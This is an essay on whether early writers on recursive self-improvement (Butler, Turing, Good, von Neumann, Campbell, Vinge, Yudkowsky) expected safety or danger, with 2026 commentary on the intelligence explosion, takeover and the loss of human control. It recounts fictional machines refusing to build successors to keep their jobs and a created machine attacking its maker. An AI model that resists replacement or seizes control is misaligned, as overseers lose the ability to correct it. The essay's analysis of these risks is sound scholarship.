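# Did the First Writers on Recursive Self-Improvement Expect Safety or Danger?

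## The argument, and what it means to expect safety or danger

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or designs a better successor, which does the same in turn. The British statistician Irving John Good gave the idea its best-known form in 1965, when he predicted an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in machine intelligence once machines design better machines. Writers had raised similar ideas since the nineteenth century. After Good, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and, from 1996, the young Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about the idea. Later readers have taken the same few pages by these people both as promises of rescue and as warnings of extinction. Some of that disagreement is about what the texts contain, but much of it comes from asking only whether a writer was an optimist,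 when the writers addressed several questions.

### Good's argument step by step

Good needed only two sentences for the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). With one missing step put back in, it runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
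3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on. (Good leaves this unstated.)
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), finds the repetition implicit in Good's wording. The philosopher David Chalmers had already explained why it should follow in *The Singularity* (2010). A machine that is better than every human at design can design a machine more intelligent than any that humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, it is one of those machines, so it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning then applies to the new machine.

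The argument can fail in several places, and Good knew some of them. It assumes that someone can build the first ultraintelligent machine, which the five lines don't prove. The British scientist B. V. Bowden said on television in 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a man would be pointless, because it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good replied that if such a machine were possible at all, spending twice as much would probably produce an ultraintelligent one.

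Chalmers also gets his sequence of ever more intelligent machines only if each machine does what it is capable of, and he lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention as things that might stop a machine from doing so. Good had come across this disinclination in a science fiction story, where a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He answered that the machine could improve itself instead, by acquiring new equipment.

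The size of the gains also matters. Ord starts from a standard model in which the capability of AI systems, A, grows at the rate dA/dt = kA^r, with k and r constant. If r equals 1, growth is exponential. If r is between 0 and 1, capability still grows, but more slowly than any exponential. If r exceeds 1, capability reaches infinity at a finite date, though Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects reality to follow the curve that far. He also shows that this model omits some cases. If the growth rate is A log A, capability grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. The same limit applies if each round of design takes a fixed time, however fast capability improves. The assumption that each machine can design a better one is consistent with all these cases, and even with gains of 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and so on forever, which never total more than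 20.

Whether people fare well is a separate question. The five lines don't specify what the machines aim to do or who owns them, and human beings appear only as a standard of comparison. Falling far behind the machines is a gap in ability, not in itself a misfortune. A patient is no worse off because a surgeon knows far more surgery, but it matters to the patient what the surgeon is trying to do. Chalmers accordingly asks first whether an explosion will happen and only then how to make a good outcome more likely. He lists both a cure for all known diseases and an end to the human race among its possible consequences.

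Anyone who concludes from the explosion that we should expect safety or danger has therefore added a premise. Ord gives several reasons why recursive self-improvement might be extremely dangerous, each with its own premise. It might speed up AI capabilities more than it speeds up safety research and public deliberation. A single unaligned system (one whose aims diverge from what its makers intend) might corrupt every system after it. Capability might jump so far between releases that society never gets to learn from the harm that moderately capable systems do. The leading developer might pull so far ahead that the winner takes all. Hopeful readings need an extra premise too, usually that the machines will do what people want, and Good stated his as a proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it.

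### Forecasts, conditions, recommendations and valuations

A forecast states what will happen. Good ended the 1965 paper with one, judging it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, though nobody did. Alan Turing also made a forecast in 1951, when he said that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Luke Muehlhauser includes the remark in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early arguments. We can't tell from this remark alone whether Turing minded the prospect.

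In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good wrote that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He added that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". Quoting only one of the two outcomes turns his conditional statement into a forecast. Staff at the Singularity Institute, the research group that Yudkowsky founded, later declined to forecast whether the explosion would go well or poorly. They did not think this was their job, because if the outcome were predetermined, there would be no point in intervening.

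A recommendation is advice to build the machine or to leave it alone. Good came close to making one in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he guessed that the cost would be enormous and then called the whole thing "cheap at the price".

A valuation rates an outcome as good or bad. In 1965 Good listed the possibility that the human race becomes redundant among the ethical problems. But in a 1994 article Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, borrowed Moravec's phrase and called future robots our "mind children". A person who accepts that comparison may be as content to leave the Earth to machines as to descendants. That person and someone horrified by the idea can both forecast that machines will replace us, but readers will call only the first an optimist.

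Once these come apart, it is no puzzle that a writer should recommend building a machine and fear it too. Suppose she puts the chance of human extinction at 50 per cent without the machine and 20 per cent with it. She will want it built, and she will be frightened of it, and both attitudes follow from the same two numbers. (The numbers are invented, but Good's paper has something of this shape: its opening sentence ties human survival to the early construction of the machine, and the docility proviso comes soon after.)

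Fear and recommendation can also sit together for a bleaker reason, namely that somebody else will build the machine anyway. The game theorist Vincent Conitzer, in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), works through a case with two players who each choose whether to start the process. Starting brings a benefit of 1 to the player who does it and expected damage of 1.5 to both. A second start adds no further damage, on the assumption that the process is either ruinous whoever begins it or not ruinous at all. The payoffs are then:

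| | The other player starts | The other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You start | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| You hold back | −1.5 | 0 |

A player who expects the other to build does better to build too, even though both would prefer that nobody did. Conitzer finds this outcome odd. He compares the players to two tenants of a possibly flammable house who each light candles because the other will, and he thinks the tenants should be able to agree not to. Still, someone can recommend building while believing it would be better if nobody built, so the recommendation is not in itself a sign of hope.

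Current writing mixes the four kinds just as freely. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark cautiously forecast that full recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable" but could arrive sooner than most institutions are ready for. For now, they think it more likely that AI will do much of the development work while people still set the research directions and judge the results. For the full version, they offer mostly conditions. If the models are sufficiently aligned and have enough research judgement, they might find solutions to the alignment problem that people have not reached, or might be wise enough to halt. Otherwise, today's rare misalignment could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control. Their valuation is that the technology could bring "enormous good". They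 recommend that the world have the option to slow or temporarily pause development, and Anthropic expects it would do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

A day later, Fortune (2026) described the company as urging an industrywide pause. That drops the condition and turns support for having the option to pause into a call to use it. Readers have misread Good in the same way over sixty years, which is unsurprising given that a reporter misread a plainly worded post within a day.

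### Irony, fiction and changes of mind

Sorting sentences this way assumes that the writer meant them, spoke in his own voice, and did not later change his mind. Each of these assumptions fails for some of the early texts.

Good joked a lot. In the 1962 essay he supposes that the first two machines are American and Russian, has them meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and expects them to connect themselves into a single machine. He calls this "a possible route to world government" and adds, "Oracles of the world unite!" Elsewhere in the essay people take the machines' political advice provided that it is sensible and comes in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". The joke about the boxes has a serious point, which is why people defer to authority. It is harder to tell how serious he is about the summit, since it follows a sober remark about the danger of machines coming into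 conflict and seems to answer it, perhaps half in earnest. In 1965 he values the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times what the economist J. M. Keynes was worth to the world. Yet in the same paragraph he tells readers that remarks they might find fanciful seem to him "very real and urgent". An explicit statement like that should be given a lot of weight, but a joke without one is weak evidence of either hope or fear.

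Fiction does not always show what its author expects. In S. Fowler Wright's 1929 story "Automata", machines learn to design their own offspring and take over completely, and humanity dies out. The narrator presents this as the inevitable next stage of evolution, while *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a history of such tales, counts the story as a warning. Both descriptions can be right, because the author may not share the narrator's calm about extinction. The difference between story and opinion is clearer in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), in which all but a handful of people have disappeared from Earth. In the afterword, he calls such a clean vanishing of the human race very unlikely. It would still be wrong to discard the stories, since Good complained that hardly anyone outside science fiction had noticed his point.

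Authors also changed their minds. Good's guess at the date moved from 1978, in the 1962 essay, to before the end of the century. The date "1965" is a little misleading for his famous paper, which grew out of talks in 1962 and 1963 and which he last amended in May 1964. Yudkowsky predicted in a 1996 article that the singularity (here, roughly, the intelligence explosion) would arrive by 2021. By 2010, as Chalmers notes, the article was labeled "obsolete", and Yudkowsky no longer endorsed either the date or the computer-hardware argument for it. A writer may withdraw a forecast without withdrawing a valuation, or the reverse. A late opinion is also poor evidence of what the same person meant thirty years earlier.

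### The question in 2026

For most of its history, the argument was about machines that nobody knew how to start building. Companies now pursue recursive self-improvement openly. Conitzer names the startups Recursive, Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop, and *RSI Is the New AGI*, a survey of the sudden interest, adds a dedicated laboratory at Sakana AI in Japan. Clark, who co-wrote the Anthropic post, put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60 per cent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). What would follow remains unsettled. In October 2026, at an event held by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group to list conditions under which starting the process would make sense. The proposals ranged from repairing cybersecurity weaknesses to making sure that the resulting AI would not take over most of the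 universe with space probes. Conitzer attributes this range to the participants having different outcomes in mind. Some imagined a stronger version of present AI that stays mostly in the digital world. Others imagined systems that run factories and robots but still reason in terms people can follow, or systems that conceive of the world in ways people cannot understand at all. He argues that there is no clear framework for judging which of these to expect, is not sure how anyone would argue for one over another, and would like clarity on that before anybody begins.

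## Before Good: Butler, von Neumann and Turing, 1863 to 1951

Several writers before Good expected machines to surpass the people who made them. Not all of them described a machine designing a better machine, the step central to Good's argument. The fullest early description is in a pulp science fiction story whose narrator considers the outcome an improvement. For each text, it helps to ask who improves the machines before asking whether the writer was worried.

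### Butler: machines that people breed

In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), the English writer Samuel Butler applied Darwin's theory of evolution to tools. He was farming sheep in New Zealand at the time and sent the piece to a Christchurch newspaper as a letter from "Cellarius". He suggested that machines are a new kingdom of life, which has followed the animals as the animals followed the plants. In his account, machines all descend from the lever and have advanced far faster than any living thing. People play the role of natural selection by keeping and refining the machines that serve them. The pocket watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive the clock to extinction. Butler concluded that we are creating our own successors, and that machines will in time hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants".

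In Butler's letter, machines make other machines, but people make the improvements. Butler remarks that machinery is already "begetting machinery", often of its own kind, which was true of any Victorian workshop where one lathe cut the parts for the next. He thought that without people the machines would be as badly off as we would be without our livestock, or worse. So the letter describes succession, the replacement of humans by machines as the leading form of intelligence, but not recursive self-improvement.

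Butler expected us to become to the machines what the horse and the dog are to us, and he thought we would probably be better off that way. Machines would have an interest in treating people well because they need people to feed them, repair them and deliver their young. He adds that eating meat has on balance made the lower animals happier. But he wavers on whether machines will always need people. He says that delivering the young will always remain our job, then a few lines later allows that machines may eventually develop reproductive organs of their own, since nothing would please people more. If they did, they would lose their reason to be kind. Butler doesn't draw that conclusion, but it follows from his own argument. It bears directly on the later debate because machines that design and build their own successors would not need people to reproduce.

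Near the end, Butler calls for "war to the death" against machines of every sort. If anyone objects that this has become impossible, he says, then our servitude has already begun. This is hard to reconcile with his praise for the "glorious creatures" who will rule us kindly. Both passages are also hard to take at face value, because he calls a watch a "little animal" and finds a vestigial organ on the bowl of a tobacco pipe.

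Butler reworked the material in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a traveller finds a country that has given up its machines. Centuries earlier, one of its professors had argued that machines would supplant the human race, and his countrymen destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years. The professor fears how fast machines are turning into something else, rather than any machine that already exists. The narrator refers to his "reasoning, or unreasoning", and another Erewhonian author replies that machines are merely limbs that people keep outside their bodies. That reply resembles the later idea of intelligence amplification, which is using machines to raise human intelligence instead of building a separate mind.

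Some reviewers read the machine chapters of *Erewhon* as mocking Darwin. Butler denied this in his preface to the second edition, dated June 1872, and professed the deepest admiration for Darwin. He said he had meant the chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at another book that he refused to name. The usual guess is *The Analogy of Religion*, by the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler. If the preface is sincere, Samuel Butler wrote the best-known Victorian warning about machines as a deliberately bad argument and worked to make it persuasive.

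Butler returned to the subject in three articles and a novel within nine years, and he admitted that the misunderstanding was his own fault because he had preferred not to explain. We therefore can't safely infer that he thought the whole subject empty. But it would be misleading to cite his call to destroy the machines as a sincere recommendation without mentioning the preface.

### Campbell: a chain of better machines

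The missing step had appeared in fiction by 1929, when the machines in Fowler Wright's "Automata" learned to design their own offspring. In *The Last Evolution*, the American writer John W. Campbell (1932) showed this process through a succession of machines.

The story opens in 2538. Machines that think and act independently keep the remaining two million people in comfort, and most of these people spend their time on games. The population had been close to ten billion in 2100. Campbell doesn't explain the decline, though he mentions that nobody needs to work. Invaders then arrive from another star with a beam that kills every living thing but leaves machines unharmed. To find a defence, the machines spend a day building a new kind of brain, F-1, and fill it with all the science that people and machines have gathered over six centuries.

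F-1 burns out its own generators building F-2. F-2 decides that its predecessor is not worth repairing, because "my type is better", and consumes it for material. It then builds a ruling machine to coordinate the defence, and finally a being of pure force that needs no metal. All this happens within days. It is recursive self-improvement in the full sense, though people still contribute. Campbell gives humans an erratic, intuitive imagination that machines lack, and the two great advances start from hints by a human scientist named Roal. F-1 follows his musings about hydrogen to a new source of power, which it builds into F-2, and F-2 makes the being of force after Roal imagines such a machine aloud.

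The machines treat people kindly throughout. They fight for humanity as their "masters and creators", and when the invaders have killed everyone else, F-2 puts up a screen to protect Roal and one colleague. The invaders still bring the human race to an end, which Roal accepts calmly. He says man was always a parasite, first on plants and then on machines, and it is better that he is gone. F-2, who narrates, agrees that machines are better than man, but it offers its record as fiction because people need hope as they need food and air. The story includes both an intelligence explosion and human extinction, but the explosion doesn't cause the extinction.

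In one less comfortable episode, F-2's first attempt at a being of force tells him that things of matter are inefficient and that it "can exist quite alone", then fires on him. F-2 escapes and destroys it with a stronger beam from the power plant that created it. His second attempt is benign, and says the first nearly destroyed all things. Campbell never explains what F-2 did differently. The happy outcome depends on F-2 having kept a weapon more powerful than his creation, and on Campbell's opening premise that machines are "designed to help and cooperate". Without that premise, the chain of machines could have ended with F-2's first attempt.

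### Von Neumann's threshold

In a lecture at Pasadena in September 1948 and a series at the University of Illinois in December 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann asked, as a theoretical question, whether a machine can build another machine at least as complicated as itself. Living things reproduce without becoming less complicated, and over the course of evolution they have become more so. Experience with factories suggests that machines can't do the same. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, apparently because the maker must contain both a complete plan of the product and the means of carrying it out. If so, each generation of machines would be less complicated than the last.

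Von Neumann's solution was a design for an automaton, which he built up in stages:

1. Take a constructor, A, which can assemble any automaton from a supply of parts if it has a description of that automaton.
2. Give A a description of A. It builds a second A, but the offspring has no description inside it and can build nothing.
3. Add a copier, B, which duplicates descriptions, and a controller, C. The controller has A build the thing described and B copy the description, and then it inserts the copy into the new automaton.
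4. Call the combination of A, B and C by the name D. With a description of D inside it, D produces a complete copy of itself, description included, and the copy can do the same.
5. Now give D a description of D together with some further device, F. The offspring has everything that D has, and F besides.

Von Neumann told his Illinois audience that automata below some minimum level of complexity can make only simpler automata. Above that level, he said, "the phenomenon of synthesis, if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and more capable than itself.

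Von Neumann was describing machines that produce better machines, and he even used the word "explosive", sixteen years before Good's most famous paper. (Good cannot have found the word in the published lectures, because their editor, Arthur Burks, did not bring them out until 1966.) But von Neumann's automata don't design anything. At the fifth stage, the plan for F can come from a human engineer or from a chance change in the description, which von Neumann compared to a genetic mutation and expected to be fatal as a rule. An automaton can also gain parts without gaining intelligence. Von Neumann's argument removes one objection to Good's, that nothing can build something better than itself, but it leaves open whether a machine could be clever enough to draw up the plan.

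In these lectures, von Neumann was interested in how organisms reproduce and in what a theory of complicated automata would need to contain. He did not call the prospect dangerous or safe, and he did not discuss owners, purposes or humanity's future.

Von Neumann appears in histories of the singularity mostly because of a conversation that his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, recalled in 1958, a year after von Neumann's death. They had discussed the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live, which Ulam wrote seemed to be approaching some essential singularity in history "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". The passage concerns technology in general and does not mention thinking machines, let alone machines that design machines. Ulam was paraphrasing, so we can't tell which of the two men chose the word "singularity", a mathematical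 term for a point at which a function stops behaving in the ordinary way. The change he described could also be for the better or for the worse. Vinge later used the word for something much more specific, and it would be a mistake to read his meaning into Ulam's recollection.

### What Turing's machines would do

Alan Turing is the most important of the precursors and the hardest to interpret. His best-known paper on the subject, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), gives two accounts of how machines might improve. In the better-known one, people build a simple machine with a childlike mind and then educate it. Turing compared this process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the machine correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution,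 because an experimenter can use intelligence instead of waiting to see what survives. In this account, much as in Butler's, people improve the machines.

The other account takes up only a few sentences, in which Turing answered the objection that a machine can't be the subject of its own thought. He said that a machine might help to write its own programs, or predict the effect of altering its own structure. It could observe the results of its own behaviour and change its programs to achieve some purpose more effectively. He called these "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams". Turing described a machine that improves itself, but he didn't say that the improved machine would also be better at making improvements, which is the step that turns self-improvement into an explosion.

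Turing took up the consequences in *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), the second in a series of radio talks on computers on the BBC's Third Programme. The BBC broadcast his talk on 15 May and repeated it on 3 July. According to *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, the Third Programme held an important position in British intellectual life. Turing's main purpose was to defend the view that it is not altogether unreasonable to call digital computers brains, and he warned listeners that he would not be entirely impartial.

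Late in the talk, Turing said that a thinking machine might turn out to be cleverer than its makers, "and then where should we be?" Perhaps we could keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, but he thought we would still feel greatly humbled as a species. Pigs or rats might in theory overtake us too, he said, but nobody worries about that because we have lived beside them for so long without their getting much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was much closer. If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium, and he called it "certainly something which can give us anxiety".

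He then declined to offer his listeners the usual comfort that some human trait will always be beyond machines. He hoped nobody would put great effort into giving machines a human shape, which he thought futile and likely to produce unpleasant results, like artificial flowers. But *Can Digital Computers Think?* closes by recommending the attempt to build a thinking machine, because it would help us find out how we think ourselves. Turing therefore names a danger and supports the research within the same few minutes. He does not explain how the machines would get ahead of us, and he says nothing about machines designing machines.

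The other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951), is the one later writers quote. Turing gave it on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme produced in Manchester in which a panel debated a guest's talk. The regular panellists included the Manchester mathematics professor Max Newman, the philosopher Michael Polanyi, and Peter Hilton, a younger mathematician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war.

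At the end of this talk Turing assumes, "for the sake of argument", that intelligent machines are a genuine possibility, and looks at the consequences of building them. He expects great opposition on religious grounds, unless toleration has advanced since Galileo's day, and also opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He thinks they are probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. Once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could converse with one another to sharpen their wits. He concludes the talk by saying that we should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, in the way that Butler mentions in *Erewhon*.

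In the passage, Turing's machines rapidly become more intelligent than humans because they live indefinitely and learn from each other. He doesn't include the key step in Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design their successors. A reader would have to supply that step from Good, or at best from Turing's own remarks of 1950 about programs that modify themselves.

Readers can also misread the word "should". In Turing's English, "we should have to expect" means "we would have to expect". He is predicting, fairly confidently, what would follow if intelligent machines were possible, not advising anybody to submit to them.

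In Butler's novel *Erewhon*, a professor predicts that machines will take control, but they never do, because the population destroys them. Turing mentions the prediction and leaves out the destruction, though a listener who knew the book could have filled it in. Turing knew the book well. His mother reported that he had been fond of it in his late teens, and she thought it had possibly set him thinking about how to construct an intelligent machine. He may also have known that Butler had disowned the argument, since his close friend Nicholas Furbank had published a study of Butler in 1948. It is unclear from the talk whether Turing was borrowing Butler's forecast, his joke, or both.

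### Was Turing joking?

Some readers take the closing sentence seriously. Muehlhauser's timeline lists it among early arguments about the risk from machines. But in 2004 Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, dismissed the visions of the future in both talks as "comic-strip stuff". Two scholars have since argued that the humour has a purpose, though they disagree about what it is.

Turing had already been through one public row over his jokes. In June 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, gave a lecture against the idea of thinking machines, and argued that no machine would write a sonnet out of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing told *The Times* the next day that he saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field of the human intellect and eventually compete on equal terms. He added that the comparison with sonnets was perhaps a little unfair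 "because a sonnet written by a machine will be better appreciated by another machine". The *British Medical Journal* supposed that he probably did not mean this to be taken too seriously.

Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, wrote to *The Times* to urge responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. He warned that even materialists would have to guard against the possible hostility of the machines, as the Erewhonians had in Butler's novel. About two years later, Turing ended a talk with *Erewhon*. He may well have been answering Trethowan, accepting the comparison but refusing to be shocked by it. No document confirms this, but it would explain why he ended with a novel.

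Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who has written widely on Turing, argued in *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) that he was following Butler in making fun of the fear of machines out of control. She calls his attitude gentle mockery with a serious edge, and suggests that he seemed almost to welcome a humiliating lesson for the human race. Some of what he wrote fits her reading very well. In the 1950 paper he described a "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they can't. He thought this too insubstantial to need refuting and suggested consolation instead, perhaps in the transmigration of souls.

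Turing is certainly mocking the objector here, but for reasoning that thinking machines must be impossible because they would be dreadful, not for fearing them. One can laugh at this inference and still agree that they would be dreadful. Turing argued the same way in a 1948 report, where he called the unwillingness to admit any rival in intellectual power "purely emotional". He was defending the possibility of intelligent machines, so he didn't need to show that they would be harmless, and he didn't try to.

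The 1951 broadcast fits Proudfoot's reading less well. In her account, Turing says that we would feel greatly humbled if runaway AI came. In his text, we would feel humbled even if we kept the machines subservient by cutting off the power. That is the mildest case, and he leaves the worse one as an open question. The pigs and rats are funny, but he uses them for contrast. He says that we have stopped worrying about them, but that the new danger is much closer. If he had wanted to make the fear of machines look silly, it would have been natural to present machines as no more of a threat than pigs.

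Bernardo Gonçalves read the irony differently in 2023, as satire with a serious point against human presumption, especially that of intellectuals who guard their position. He argues that Turing made much the same case every year from 1947 to 1951. In 1947 Turing predicted that the "masters" of the new computers would resist having their jobs mechanised. In 1948 he wrote that intellectual people have more to lose than others from admitting a rival, and in 1950 that they are more inclined to rest their belief in human superiority on the power of thought. On this view, Turing looked forward to being surpassed rather than fearing it, because it would bring down people who thought too well of themselves.

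Much evidence supports the part about intellectuals. Turing's heretical talk singles them out by name, and he gave it on a programme whose regular panel consisted largely of professors and their colleagues, so the joke about frightened intellectuals would have been aimed at people in the room. He also tells them they are probably wrong to fear for their jobs. He expects the machines to outthink them, but he also expects them to be kept busy trying to follow the machines' thinking.

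Gonçalves has weaker evidence that Turing envisioned a better society than that he was teasing intellectuals. In the broadcast, Turing says that "we", as a species, would feel humbled, and he doesn't single out any class of people. Gonçalves reads the line about "Utopian dreams" as a sign that Turing was optimistic about his project. In the 1950 paper, the line refers to programs that modify themselves, and Turing claims that they will soon be feasible, not that they are desirable. Gonçalves also suggests that machines educated by individuals, not by states or large companies, would help to distribute power. He cites a remark that Newman recalled in his 1955 obituary of Turing, about proud owners who would repeat the funny things their machines had said that morning, as parents do with a little boy. That joke about ownership is not enough to support a political theory. It is also unclear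 how power would spread among people if machines had taken control.

Even so, Gonçalves's refusal to choose between a joke and a serious claim is better supported than Copeland's reading or the timeline's. Denis Williams, who knew Turing at Cambridge, remembered that with him "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". They are mixed in the two 1951 talks as well, where Turing reasons soberly about machines that don't die and that learn from one another, but surrounds this with comic remarks about religious toleration and frightened professors. Judging by the texts, he still expected machines to overtake us if they could think at all, and he expected them to take control eventually.

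It is much harder to say how Turing felt about machines taking control. He used the words "danger" and "anxiety" on the air, but he ended his 1950 paper by hoping that machines would eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields. These are compatible, since he could want machines to compete with people without wanting them to rule. But he did not say in either talk what the machines would do with control once they had it, or whether people could influence that beforehand. *Erewhon* doesn't settle the question, because Butler had described both kindly masters and a war to the death. We might have learned more from Turing's tone of voice, but no recording of his voice seems to have survived.

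## Good from 1959 to 1965: rescue, with a condition attached

Turing's talks left out the step in which machines design their successors. His former colleague Irving John Good (1916–2009) supplied it. Good joined the codebreakers at Bletchley Park in 1941, straight from a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge, and worked with Turing on German naval ciphers for nearly two years. They worked together again at Manchester after the war. Good became known as a Bayesian statistician, one who treats a probability as a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. He liked to put odds on things, though he left some without a number.

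Good described the intelligence explosion in a 1959 IBM research report, a short 1962 chapter and a long 1965 paper. He named extermination as a possible outcome in the report but didn't mention it in the chapter. In the paper he wrote that the machine would bring great benefit only if it was docile, and readers still disagree about how seriously he meant that condition.

### 1959: the last page of a report on perceptrons

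The report began as a lecture that Good gave to IBM researchers in Yorktown Heights, New York, in December 1958. Most of it concerns the perceptron, a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had modelled loosely on the brain. A simple perceptron has a grid of sensory points, each on or off, connected at random to a layer of association units. Each unit takes the number of active points that excite it, x, subtracts the number that inhibit it, y, and multiplies the result by its current value, v. It passes the output, (x − y)v, to one of two response units. To train the machine, the experimenter chooses which response unit sends back reinforcement, which raises v in the association units connected to it. Rosenblatt hoped that such a machine could learn to sort shapes such as squares and circles without anyone programming definitions of them, or even understanding the classes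 beforehand.

Good was interested in Rosenblatt's work but not reverent about it. He listed picking a good name and getting a lot of publicity among Rosenblatt's main contributions, and observed that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems. He also mentioned a proposal to simulate the nervous systems of simple animals, and said he was rather shaken by the idea of a large steel lobster wandering about Westchester County. Two pages later, he mentioned the extermination of the human race in a drier tone.

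Before that, Good had defined learning in a way that helps to explain his remedy. An organisation with an aim and a procedure for pursuing it learns if it changes the procedure in the light of experience and tends to improve it. Good called the method of changing the procedure a type II procedure, which the organisation can also learn to improve, and so on upwards. An automaton that could detect when it had found a better way to classify its experiences might "reward" itself, and so improve without any outward response. Everything in this scheme can change except the aim, which Good took as given. He didn't ask whether a machine that revises its own procedures at every level would leave its aim alone.

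Good then guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, give or take a factor of 1½, or about 13 to 30 years. He was assuming that somebody would manage it within a century, which he thought "odds on". He saw the number of neurons in the human cortex, about five thousand million by his figure, as a reason to doubt an early date. The reasons he gave for an early date were that electronic units would be perhaps a million times as fast as neurons within ten years, and that engineers can select intelligently, whereas evolution is wasteful and blind.

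In two short paragraphs at the end of the report, Good described what would happen if people built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million. He expected that it could start designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. The result would be either Utopia or extermination, depending on "how the problem is handled by the machines".

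It isn't obvious which problem Good meant. It may be the explosion as a whole, but the sentence directly follows one about people no longer needing to work, so "the problem" could be what to do with a population that has become unnecessary. On that reading, if the machines exterminate people, they do it to solve the problem of idleness. Six years later Good wrote that the human race might become redundant, which fits this reading quite well but doesn't prove it.

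On either reading, the machines decide. People influence those decisions beforehand, by giving the machines what Good called "the aim of serving human beings". He called this the important thing, and evidently thought it still had to be done. He offered no method, and his account of perceptrons does not supply one. An experimenter can reinforce the answer "square", but it is far from clear what to reinforce to produce a lasting wish to serve humanity.

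The last paragraph of the report receives much less attention, although it contains a practical safety proposal. Good thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it came near a "critical size". There would then be only a very short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore considered it especially important to simulate intelligence on general-purpose computers, because this would lengthen the transition and give people "a chance to adapt to the future situation". Sixty-seven years later, Ord has much the same worry about large jumps in capability.

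Work on ordinary computers might give people some experience of moderately intelligent machines, as Good hoped, but it might also bring the critical size closer. Still, the proposal shows that in 1959 he was thinking about the speed of the change as well as the aims of the machines. He wanted to slow the change by starting the research earlier, which is relevant to the word "early" when it appears in 1965.

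### 1962: the god from the machine

*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* appeared in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of "partly-baked ideas" that Good himself edited. Good began with Turing's 1950 paper and went on to a route by which people might reach the explosion:

1. Build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, one "totally unable to play draughts".
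2. At many times the expense, build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby.
3. For a further small percentage of the cost, reach the level of the baby Newton, or better.
4. Educate this machine, show it how it is built, and have it design a successor that is bigger and much cheaper for what it does.

Good thought the main problem was building the equivalent of a lizard. He reasoned that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, and its ancestors were human for only about a million of them, so most of the work must lie in the earlier stages. This argument rests on an assumption he didn't defend, that engineering difficulty roughly follows evolutionary time.

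After the fourth step, Good expected an "explosive" development in science, meaning far faster progress than ever before. He expected medicine to advance enormously from one month to the next, and thought human scientists might have only a minor role. He was describing an explosion of discoveries, and didn't write about an explosion of intelligence until the later paper. The idea was older than the IBM report, since his note on this passage refers to a page of the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* from 1951.

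In the chapter, the machines' successes cause problems. They eliminate disease, which leads to overpopulation, and design efficient low-grade robots, which leave too little work for people. Good expected the main machines to make political and economic suggestions, and thought they would need to, to compensate for problems "created by their own existence". The robots would take orders from people, but their "brains" would probably be in the main machines, in continuous communication with their bodies. Good didn't discuss who would control a robot if the person giving it orders and the machine housing its brain disagreed.

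All this assumes that the machines are properly "motivated", a word Good put in quotation marks when he first used it. This condition corresponds to the 1959 report's aim of serving people, but it is much less specific. Good considered the objection that a machine can't have motives because it feels neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, and that machines might turn out to feel pleasure and pain after all. The missile example answers the objection well because it shows that a machine can pursue a target without feeling anything, though a weapon is an odd example for a chapter about helpful machines.

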